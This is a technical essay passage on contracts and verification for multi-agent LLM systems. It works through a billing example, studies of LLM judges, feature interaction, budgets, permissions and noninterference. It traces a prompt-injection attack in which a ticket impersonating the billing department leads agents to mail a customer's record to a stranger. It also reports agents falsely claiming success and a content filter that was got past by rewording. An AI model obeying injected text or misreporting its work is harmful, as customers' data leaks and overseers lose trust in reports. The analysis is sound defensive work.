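| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 6.10 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.17 | 6.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 5.23 |
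| Mistral Large 3 | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.20 | 6.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 5.57 |

The paper's headline result is that soft violations rose from almost none to about six per session when agents had a contract. There are two ways to read this result, and the contract did not improve soft behaviour on either. Bhardwaj attributes the rise to measurement: agents without a contract had no soft clauses to be measured against, so the contract exposed failures that had been there all along. Finding such failures is useful, but the benefit comes from measuring, and a checklist applied to ordinary logs could provide it too. Bhardwaj also writes that the same evaluator scored both groups, and that the sessions without a contract were replayed afterwards for scoring. If the replay covered the soft clauses properly, the agents without a contract really did break fewer of them, and the contract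 made soft behaviour worse.

One clause may account for most of the soft violations. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 of them over six turns, with a soft compliance of 0.831. Six soft clauses, with one failing on nearly every turn, would produce about these figures.

The figures for hard clauses are better evidence of a benefit, with statistically significant improvements for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. In these sessions the software logged hard violations but did not act on them, so the gain must have come from the rules in the prompt or from rewrites triggered by soft violations. However, a high score does not show that the hard guarantee held, because the scores average over clauses and turns, and a single hard violation breaks the guarantee. Claude's score of 0.946 corresponds to 1.93 hard violations per session, and Mistral's 0.882 to 4.23. The paper does not report p, the share of sessions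 with no hard violation.

Another 600 sessions tested contracts with parts removed. Removing recovery lowered a composite reliability score by about 0.21, and Bhardwaj concludes that recovery contributes most. But for all four models in this test, soft compliance was identical to three decimal places with and without recovery. The composite fell because recovery is one of its components. Such close agreement between separate sessions is also odd, because the models' outputs are random.

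In 720 sessions, a hostile message arrived at the third turn, and hard compliance among agents with a contract stayed at 0.911 or above afterwards. The paper gives no matching figure for agents without a contract. The remaining 240 sessions ran for 12 turns to test a prediction that an agent's drift away from its contract levels off. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth, so the sessions were too short to show whether drift levels off.

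All of these results rest on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, including in sessions where it was also the agent. The paper describes a comparison with a human expert over 7,200 judgments but does not report how well the model and the expert agreed. It also lists tool-using agents as still to be tested, and the mail agent uses tools.

Bhardwaj also found that words such as "prohibited" in the contract's rules triggered Microsoft Azure's default content filter, which blocked 40–60% of sessions until Bhardwaj softened the wording and chose a looser filter. Because rules in a prompt are part of the agent's input, adding them can change more than the behaviour they describe.

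### Splitting a task until each result can be checked

Small tasks are often easier to check than large ones. Tomašev and colleagues use this in a rule they call contract-first decomposition. An orchestrator may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps splitting the task until every piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

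Under this rule the orchestrator could not delegate "write to the forty customers" as a single task. It would split the task into finding each address, inserting each record and writing each note. Code can verify the first two against the database. The note is still too subjective to verify this way, so the orchestrator might divide it into an apology, an explanation and a statement of the refund. Code could then verify the refund figure.

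Further splitting does not help with the rest. The apology might accept the blame while the explanation puts it on the customer's bank, so the letter could contradict itself even if each passage is acceptable alone. Consistency, clarity and tone are qualities of the whole letter, so somebody has to read all of it to judge them. A program's design also has to be judged as a whole, because a program can be impossible to maintain even though every function passes its tests.

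Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and that an error may surface long after everyone has accepted the result. They propose that the agent post a financial stake beforehand and lose it if a panel rules against the work. That might discourage carelessness, but it cannot undo an action such as sending a letter. Each time a task is split, there is also another result to verify and another handoff, and for a small task this overhead can exceed the task's value.

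Song instead writes the contract for the whole system first, because outputs that look plausible separately can combine into something invalid. Song then writes contracts for single agents and for the handoffs where responsibility, evidence or permissions change. The two approaches suit different requirements. Checking the parts is enough for e-mail privacy, as in the earlier proof about single-customer packets, but whether the letters are clear has to be checked on the finished letters.

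### Which clauses anyone can check

Code can easily check some clauses in the mail agent's contract. Others need a judge, a second language model that reads the draft or the trace and gives a verdict. Several have parts that need to be checked in different ways.

| Clause | Code can decide | A model has to judge | Nobody can yet check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One customer's record and address in the request | Whether the customer number and address match the database | Whether free text in the record concerns somebody else | |
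| No information about another customer | Whether the draft contains another customer's name, number or address | Whether it describes another customer without naming them | What the recipient could infer by adding what they already know |
| Nothing false in the note | Whether the refund figure is right | Whether the explanation agrees with the record | Whether a promise that the fault will not recur will prove true |
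| Right address, exact record, one letter | All of it | | |
| Length and token limits | All of it | | |
| Courtesy | | All of it | |
| No letter while a soft clause is failing | Whether a verdict of "pass" on every soft clause came before sending | Whether the verdict on courtesy was right | |

Nobody can check in advance that the agent will follow these clauses on every request it might receive. This matters less for clauses that code can check, because the software only has to check each letter before it goes out.

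Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, build such a gate. Their contracts use only facts that code can establish, such as which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a stored value, and how many calls it has made. Two of the mail agent's clauses would become:

always (send is called → recipient = address in the request)

number of sends ≤ 1

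The software turns each contract into a small automaton that allows or blocks every proposed tool call. It also distinguishes broken guarantees from broken assumptions, so the company would know whether to repair the mail agent or the orchestrator. On four benchmarks, the method was competitive with model judges and other safeguards, with a small fraction of the delay per call.

Developers often leave such checks undone. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a 2026 study of three agent benchmarks, found that airline booking tools often did not stop an agent from cancelling a flight that had already flown, and left the model to avoid the mistake. Simple validation of tool calls, fixed formats and built-in confirmation steps could enforce many of the policies' requirements with little effort. Models need this help, since even frontier models failed some of the 33 tasks in *ContractBench*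 (2026), which required agents to use data from a tool before it expired and pass it on without changing a byte. Larger models were not consistently better.

### When the checker can err

For the remaining clauses the company depends on a judge, and judges vary widely in accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges chosen for their results on other benchmarks were about 86% to 92% accurate on four new ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on 150 hand-checked judgments. But *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 decisions about whether an agent had broken a policy, and the judge found violations in 77% of cases while the humans found them in 20%. The judge missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms.

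A judge may not be given the information it needs to detect a fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. One judge saw only the request and the final reply, so when a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge's input was identical to that of the fault-free run. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it would have flagged the fault-free run just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A Claude Code orchestrator sees only the final message, so it has the same limitation as the first judge unless the developer also gives it the trace.

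A judge given the full task specification may still fail to detect a false report of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish runs in which an agent had succeeded from runs in which it had wrongly reported success. On a customer-service benchmark, no set-up scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full specification. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models, so current models may do better.

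A fallible checker changes what a contract guarantees. For example, if a judge checks packets before they reach the mail agent, the first line of the basic rule establishes only that the judge approved the packet, but the second line still requires the packet to be correct.

Suppose 1 letter in 100 would disclose something about another customer, and a judge stops 90% of these and 5% of the good letters. Out of 10,000 letters, 10 bad ones and 9,405 good ones go out. The leak rate among letters sent falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, which is a large improvement but still doesn't meet the absolute rule in the contract. The judge also stops 585 letters, of which 495 are fine. If a person has to review them all, they may start approving them without a proper look, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues describe for overseers who face too many requests.

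Errors also distort any estimate of p. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. If a judge flags a share q of all cases, catches a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean cases, the true violation rate is

v = (q − f) / (s − f).

In *PROBE*, q was 0.768, s was 0.905 and f was 0.733, so the correction recovers the humans' 20%. The correction is fragile when a judge is this poor. If f had been 0.70, the same number of flags would have meant a violation rate of 33%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. Changing the model behind the mail agent could make the old correction wrong.

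An attacker could also cause the errors deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues list attacks in which an agent's output contains instructions aimed at the model that verifies it. In the billing job, whoever writes a support ticket could try this if the ticket's text reaches the judge.

Checkers can also fail for ordinary reasons. If the customer database times out while code is searching a draft for other customers' names, the search finds nothing, and poorly written software would record a pass. Song therefore distinguishes a lookup that found nothing from one that failed, and lets a judge return "indeterminate" as well as "pass" or "fail". For safety clauses, indeterminate counts as a failure, so the letter would be held.

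To learn how often bad letters still get through, the company needs people to read some of the letters it sends. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample. But if 1 in 940 sent letters is bad, a sample of 300 would contain no bad letters about 73% of the time, and finding none would rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 100.

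## Failures at the handoff when every agent does its own job

The leak to forty customers could happen even though every agent met its own requirement, because the requirements were incomplete. Telephone engineers had the same problem decades ago because the optional features they sold all modified the same phone call.

*Feature interaction*, a 2002 research review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, explains that different developers usually add such features over time and test each one in isolation. In one of its examples, caller A has a screening feature that blocks calls to C, while B forwards calls to C when busy. When A dials B and B is busy, the network connects A to C despite A's screening. If the network refuses to forward the call, B's feature stops working instead. One of the review's definitions of an interaction is that each feature satisfies its own properties alone but the combined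 system does not satisfy all of them, which fits the billing job well.

Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) describes a leak of this kind. Bob writes to Alice through a remailer that hides his address, then goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply. When Alice's next message reaches his real mailbox, the automatic reply goes out from his real address. Alice learns who Bob is, even though the remailer and the automatic reply both work as designed.

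### An accident with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the same thing happens in physical accidents. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told Control, a trade magazine for process engineers. In her view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises when components interact in a larger setting. Software makes the problem worse because it links more components more tightly.

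The argument is against studying components separately and combining the results. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare list the assumptions behind this practice: components operate independently, they act the same alone as in the whole, and feedback loops do not matter. Assume-guarantee reasoning is less vulnerable to this argument than older methods because a contract states what a component depends on, but someone must still identify every dependence that matters.

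Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost during its descent in December 1999, is a well-documented case. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and a touchdown signal made the software shut down the descent engines. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, tests showed that unfolding the legs, which happened while the lander still hung from its parachute, also produced a touchdown signal. The software accepted any signal that lasted two consecutive readings. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software probably shut down the engines as soon as it began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at about 22 metres per second. No flight data exist to confirm this, so investigators could not rule out other causes.

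In contract terms, the software assumed that two touchdown readings in a row could occur only on the ground, and no other component guaranteed this. Engineers knew the assumption was false. Dr. Dobb's reports that they had required the software to ignore false signals, but the requirement didn't describe the signals from the legs. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that the software's own specification did not require immunity to brief signals. Whether the software broke its contract therefore depends on which document counts as the contract. Either way, a fact that one group of engineers knew did not reach the group that needed it.

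Leveson's alternative, a method called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers begin with a constraint on the whole system, such as "the engines must not stop while the lander is in the air", and then work out which parts of the design enforce it.

### Five gaps in the billing job

The developer's requirements for the five billing components allow similar accidents. In each example below, every component meets its own requirement.

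*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence on whether real agents fall into these gaps. It reports more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with agents built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents acted for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files, so conditions were harder than in the billing job. However, the agents shared a goal in about three quarters of the scenarios.

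**An orchestrator can leave out context that a subagent needs.** Suppose a customer reports a fault in a ticket, mentions that a former partner still reads the e-mail account on file, and asks for a letter by post. The ticket-reading agent reports all of this accurately. The orchestrator passes the full report to the coding agent, which needs it to reproduce the fault, but gives the mail agent only the customer's record and e-mail address. The mail agent sends the record to that address, and the former partner reads it.

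The contract lacks a guarantee by the orchestrator that each mail request includes any restriction the customer has placed on contact. A developer could make this a required field, filled in with "none" if there are no restrictions, and have code reject requests without it. *Maat* (2026) proposes checks for required fields at handoffs. Code can confirm that the field is filled in, but not that the orchestrator took account of every ticket. A developer also cannot foresee every kind of fact that might matter, so a better contract only partly closes this gap. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that delegating agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements, which a developer could easily have listed as fields.

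**The orchestrator can misread a subagent's result.** The database agent returns each payment marked "status: approved", meaning that the customer's bank approved the original payment. The orchestrator takes this to mean that the manager approved the refund, and asks the database agent to change the charges. The agent does so, because its only requirement is to change a charge when asked.

Here the contract needs a definition of "approved" and a separate approval record that names the charge, the amount and the manager. Code can check for that record before any charge changes, so these additions would close the gap almost completely. They would help less with reports in prose, where "no double charges found" could mean that none exist or that the agent searched only last month. Zave describes a similar failure between telephone features. A conference service calls Alice, whose call-finding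 feature plays a message asking the caller to wait. The conference service treats the message as a person answering, asks for a PIN, gets none and hangs up before Alice can reach the phone.

**A duty that each agent leaves to another.** A stranger writes a ticket in the name of customer 31 and gives a new e-mail address. The ticket reader reports what the ticket contains, the orchestrator puts the new address in the mail request, and the mail agent sends the record there. Each requirement would be reasonable if some other agent confirmed the address, but no agent has that duty. (Tickets that contain instructions to the agents raise a further problem, about authority.)

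The contracts lack a clause in which one named component guarantees that the address matches the one on file. Contracts work well here because the mail agent's contract already assumes a correct address, so a developer who looks for the matching guarantee will find none. Agents are unlikely to check the address unprompted. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. They conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself checks these claims.

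**Conflicting subtasks.** The coding agent's repair includes a routine that reverses any double charge it finds. Meanwhile, the database agent reverses the same forty charges with the manager's approval. Each affected customer gets two refunds, one of them unapproved.

A clause giving the database agent the sole right to change existing charges would prevent this, and the developer could spot the clash beforehand by comparing what the two agents may write to. Agents that edit the same code can also conflict in other ways. But some requirements are incompatible however they are worded. Calder and colleagues mention a user with both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. When a second call arrives, the network can't both hold it for that user and forward it, so somebody has to decide which feature takes priority. Zave notes that a priority rule creates an interaction on purpose, because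 the lower-priority feature no longer behaves as described.

The orchestrator and the manager are waiting for each other. The orchestrator holds the letters until the manager approves the refunds, while the manager wants to read the letters before approving anything. None of the requirements has a time limit, so nobody violates a requirement by waiting.

As in the earlier deadlock over the patch, the missing clause is a deadline or a rule about who goes first. Retrying does not replace that clause, as another of Zave's examples shows. Alice and Bob each switch on a feature that calls the other as soon as both phones are free. The features place their calls at the same moment, both calls fail because a phone is busy, and both features try again after the same short wait, indefinitely.

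When a deadline passes, an agent can stop waiting for a reply, but the work it requested may be unfinished, and it may handle that badly. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final work while requests to other agents were still unanswered, and did so more often in larger teams. The software gave the lead agents no way to tell a slow reply from a deadlock. A contract with a deadline therefore also has to specify what happens when the deadline passes.

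### How often systems of language models fail

The most widely used data come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. The frameworks ran models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Human experts agreed closely when they applied the scheme, and a language model then labelled the full set.

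| Category | Share of failures | Types it includes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | about 44% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | about 24% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

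These are shares of the failures found, so they do not measure how likely a run is to fail. They also vary between revisions of the paper, as *Maat* warns.

Only some of these failures occur between agents that each did their job. In others, an agent broke its contract, for example by disobeying a clear specification. Even in the second category, the most common failure is within a single agent, whose action doesn't match its reasoning. This accounts for about 13% of all failures, while withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3%. Dropped context may be more common than these figures suggest, because it can show up later as a failed verification or a wrong result.

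Small error rates at each handoff add up over a run. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found misalignment in 62.1% of 330 traces from ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company. A typical run had about 20 handoffs. Assuming that handoffs fail independently, the paper estimates that 94.4% to 97.7% of them are faithful, depending on which failure types count. At those rates, 37% to 68% of runs with 20 handoffs would have at least one failure. The true failure rate at handoffs could be lower, because some of the failures counted happen inside a single agent.

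Newer models seem to show fewer types of failure per trace, but they still verify their work poorly. In a follow-up with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure types per trace, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Incorrect verification was nearly universal. The researchers advise developers to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may declare a fault fixed, and to let ordinary code decide when a task ends.

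The number of errors individual agents make can be a poor predictor of whether the system succeeds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among open-weight models, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, which suggests that checking each agent's reasoning would not have separated good runs from bad ones. Agents failed to recover from an error in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones, but this difference is less informative because agents that correct their mistakes will usually reach the right answer. Debate differs from delegation, however, and the models were fairly small, so these results may not apply to orchestrators and subagents.

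### Whether an orchestrator contains errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directs the subagents and cross-checks their work. The hybrid arrangement adds direct messages between subagents. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate as equals. In the independent arrangement, agents never communicate, and the software simply joins their outputs.

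The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level error factor | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Agents without an orchestrator could not have failed 17 times as often as the single agent, which already failed 53.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues define the trace-level factor as a measure of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, and estimate it from the tokens in each trace. For failed tasks, they put the growth in errors at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the 17-fold figure. If a task fails whenever any of n agents makes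 an error, and each errs independently with probability p, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. Splitting the task can then multiply the failure rate by no more than the number of agents, and the main experiments used at most four.

In the study's breakdown of errors by type, agents omitted needed context at a rate of 8.3% under central coordination, compared with 24.1% when they worked independently and 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. So an orchestrator that compares results can recover context as well as lose it. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% under central coordination but 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, where agents had more ways to communicate.

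The effect of central coordination depended heavily on the task. It raised the average score on a financial analysis benchmark by 80.8%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately, but lowered the score on a Minecraft crafting benchmark by 50.3%. In the Minecraft tasks, the orchestrator assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although a single agent could finish in three steps. All arrangements had the same total token budget, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the work itself. A company willing to spend more tokens might see smaller losses, and the models tested are now at least a year old.

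### Are these just specification errors?

A defender of contracts can reply that these failures do not count against compositional reasoning. In each billing example, someone can name a clause that was missing, so the contracts were inadequate and the rules for combining them did not apply. Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires the guarantees to imply every assumption. If the lander's engineers had written down what the software assumed about touchdown signals, they would have found that no guarantee implied it.

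Leveson would accept much of this. *safe by design* (2020), a blog post about Leveson's talks at an MIT workshop, reports the view that accidents always come down to errors in design. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides based on STAMP, notes that software can correctly implement requirements that specify unsafe behaviour. The disagreement is over how to find the error. A developer who starts from the mail agent has little reason to think about former partners who read old inboxes. One who starts from "no customer record leaves the company except to that customer" is more likely to ask who else might read the e-mail.

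A missing clause is also much easier to identify after a failure than before one. Calder and colleagues agree that formal descriptions help because they force engineers to state their assumptions, and mistaken assumptions often cause interactions. But ten years after the first workshop on the subject, most published results were still proofs of concept that confirmed interactions researchers already expected. Telephone features had fixed signals and far fewer possible inputs than a language-model agent, so interactions between agents are likely to be harder to predict.

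The reply is persuasive for unowned duties, ambiguous fields and competing rights to change a record, because a developer can find all of these by comparing written clauses before the system runs. It is weakest for dropped context. The orchestrator writes its instructions during the run, and the clause that would cover every case is "pass on whatever is relevant". Code cannot check whether the orchestrator has done so, and a model acting as judge could miss the same detail the orchestrator missed.

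*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. The earlier proof about single-customer packets is a counterexample to this as a general rule, because it establishes a property of the whole system from its parts. But the conclusion holds for finding missing clauses, because a local check compares a component only with the clauses somebody has already written. Tests of the whole system can reveal missing clauses, provided the tested system matches the one that will actually run. Engineers tested the lander's leg deployment with faulty wiring, and NASA records that they did not repeat the full test after correcting the wiring.

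## Authority, budgets and information that cross a handoff

One short clause, repeated at every handoff, is enough to establish some system properties, so nobody has to search for missing clauses. A spending limit is the simplest example.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a research system in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, running up a bill of $47,000. They propose giving every agent a contract that limits its tokens, calls, money and time. An orchestrator writes a smaller contract for each subagent, and the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own, a rule Ye and Tan call a conservation law.

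### Budgets

The law limits what the whole system spends, however many layers of delegation it has. Let b(v) be agent v's budget, s(v) the amount v spends itself, and T(v) the total spent by v and all the agents below it. Every agent must satisfy

s(v) + Σ b(c) ≤ b(v),

where the sum runs over the subagents c to which v delegates. The proof is an induction that starts at the bottom of the delegation tree:

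- An agent with no subagents spends only s(v), so T(v) ≤ b(v).
- Suppose every subagent c of v has T(c) ≤ b(c). Then T(v) = s(v) + Σ T(c) ≤ s(v) + Σ b(c) ≤ b(v).

At the top of the tree, this means that the system's total spending cannot exceed the orchestrator's budget.

Suppose the orchestrator in the billing job has 100,000 tokens, keeps 20,000 and gives 20,000 to each of its four subagents. If the coding agent passes 8,000 to a helper, it has 12,000 left, and no other agent needs information about the helper. The proof therefore also covers systems that create subagents during a run. Ye and Tan let unspent tokens return to a common pool when an agent finishes, which is safe as long as the finished agent can't spend them too.

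The proof assumes that no agent overspends its own budget, and this is hard to enforce because the software learns how many tokens a call used only after the call returns. Ye and Tan ran a three-agent research pipeline on 50 topics and report no violations of the conservation law, but they counted the tokens allocated to agents rather than the tokens used. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The pipeline's limit was 100,000, so if the other two agents had used the 60,000 left after that agent's allocation, the total would have been 116,000.

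If a monitor checks only between calls, each agent can overshoot by up to one call, and n agents by up to n calls. A stricter monitor would cap the length of every reply and refuse to start a call unless the remaining budget covers the input and the longest permitted reply. Telling an agent its budget in the prompt does not replace these controls, because models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight.

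Limits can also reduce quality somewhat. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents without contracts could take six rounds of revision instead of three, so part of the token reduction comes from allowing fewer rounds.

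A budget helps ensure that the billing job ends. If every action uses at least one token and the monitor blocks actions the budget doesn't cover, a run with B tokens can take at most B actions. But an orchestrator and a manager waiting for each other use no tokens, so the job also needs a time limit. Subagents can work in parallel, so their time limits don't add up the way tokens do. Each subagent's deadline only has to be no later than its parent's.

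### Permissions that can only shrink

The same induction works for permissions. If every agent gives a subagent only permissions that it holds itself, then

permissions(subagent) ⊆ permissions(parent) ⊆ … ⊆ permissions(orchestrator),

and no agent in the tree can do anything that the orchestrator may not do. Unlike a token, a permission isn't used up, so an agent can give the same one to several subagents.

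In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) call this rule delegation monotonicity. They report that no current protocol for communication between agents enforces it, so an agent can pass on a capability it was never granted.

Instructions don't limit what an agent's credentials allow, so something outside the agents has to enforce limits on their permissions. The software that starts a subagent must compute the subagent's permissions from its parent's, and each tool must check the caller's permissions on every call. A subagent's credentials should also expire when its task ends. Zheng and Zhang found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, does not require credentials to expire when a session closes.

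Agents must also have no other way to obtain credentials. If they share one credential store, as in Anthropic's hosted service, a short tool list may not limit a subagent that can reach the store another way.

Even with perfect enforcement, the guarantee is modest. The orchestrator in the billing job must hold every permission it hands out, including those for reading records, changing charges and sending e-mail. The rule keeps the subagents within that set, but it doesn't ensure that they use their permissions for the right person. Combining permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous.

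### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Neither the ticket reader nor the strangers who write tickets can open customer records, but the database agent can, and it will open them for anyone whose request reaches it through the orchestrator.

Language models are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and data in the same form. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines the term. Suppose a ticket contains a sentence, worded like a note from the billing department, asking for customer 12's record to go to an address given in the note. The sentence could travel through the system like this:

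1. The ticket reader must report accurately what the tickets contain, so its report includes the sentence.
2. The orchestrator reads the report in the same conversation as the company's own instructions and treats the sentence as part of the job.
3. The orchestrator asks the database agent for customer 12's record, and the database agent returns the record, as its requirement says.
4. The orchestrator passes the record and the address to the mail agent, which sends the letter.

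All four subagents met their requirements, and no permissions expanded during delegation, but the text gained authority. It began as a stranger's sentence, and the database agent received it as a request from the orchestrator, indistinguishable from a legitimate one. A tester could show that the database agent resists hostile text in its own inputs and still miss this attack, because the database agent never saw the ticket.

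Filtering the text is unreliable. Zheng and Zhang note that older injection attacks, such as those on databases, targeted programs that interpreted text by fixed rules, while a language model responds to text probabilistically. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software did no sanitising.

A more reliable fix is to attach to each request a record of whose text influenced it. The database agent's software could then check whether the ticket's author may see customer 12's record, and refuse the request if not. Applied strictly, this check would also block legitimate refunds, since they start with a ticket too. The authority for a legitimate refund has to come from the manager's approval record for that charge.

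### Leaks that no single run reveals

In the ticket attack, the violation occurs at a definite step, when the letter is sent, but some leaks have no such step. Suppose the company limits its daily refunds, and the orchestrator moves customer 7's refund from Monday to Friday whenever customer 8's is large. The letter to customer 7 gives Friday as the refund date and contains nothing from anyone else's record. But if customer 7 knows how the system works, they can infer something about customer 8 from the date.

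A person reading the trace would see an ordinary letter. To find the leak, a tester has to compare two runs that differ only in customer 8's record and check whether customer 7's letter changes.

Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs: if somebody deletes all the secret inputs, the public outputs must stay the same. A later version covers systems that make random choices. For any two traces t₁ and t₂ that the system can produce, it must also be able to produce a trace t₃ with

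secret inputs of t₃ = secret inputs of t₁

public events of t₃ = public events of t₂.

An outsider who sees the public events then cannot rule out any of the possible secret inputs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why noninterference is not an ordinary safety property. A safety property classifies each trace as good or bad on its own. Whether noninterference permits a trace depends on which other traces the system can produce, so it is a condition on the whole set of traces, which the paper calls a hyperproperty. An average over all runs is another example, as is the mail agent's compliance rate p. Rules about permissions, by contrast, are conditions on single traces, so the simple induction works for them.

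Two of the earlier results about contracts therefore fail for secrecy. Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem does not apply because it covers only properties of single traces, as McLean points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994). Refinement can also break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It meets the requirement because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, since the original could behave the same way, but it reveals the secret every time. A developer who sets a language model to always choose its most likely output also removes possible traces, and could expose a dependence on the secret that randomness had hidden.

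The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which depends only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. If the original system chooses among its three options with equal probability, it outputs 1 two thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one third of the time when the secret is 0, so anyone who can watch enough runs will learn the secret.

### Two secure systems that leak when joined

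*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting secure components does not always produce a secure system. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example.

System A counts every secret message it receives or sends. At some point it publicly announces "stop" and then whether the count so far was odd or even. An outsider learns nothing about the secret inputs from this, because A can send an extra secret message at any time, which changes an odd count to an even one. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it.

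When A and B are connected, each receives the other's secret messages, and A's "stop" signals when B should stop counting. Each message between them increases both counts by one, but a secret input from outside increases only one system's count.

| Secret inputs from outside | Messages between A and B | A's count | B's count | Public announcements |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | even, even |
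| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | odd, odd |
| One, to A | 2 | 3 | 2 | odd, even |
| One, to A | 3 | 4 | 3 | even, odd |

If the announcements differ, an outsider knows that at least one secret input arrived. Before the systems were connected, each one's own random messages hid its secret inputs. Once they are connected, both counts include the same random messages, so comparing the counts cancels those messages out.

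This example leaks only one fact, but a leak can be total. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes a device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, and a supply of random bits R. It publishes

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R,

where ⊕ adds two bits and drops the carry, and it sends R out on a secret channel. Alone, the device is provably secure because L looks random to anyone without R. If somebody connects the secret channel back to the second input, H₂ becomes R, the two copies of R cancel, and L = H₁. The device publishes its secret input in full.

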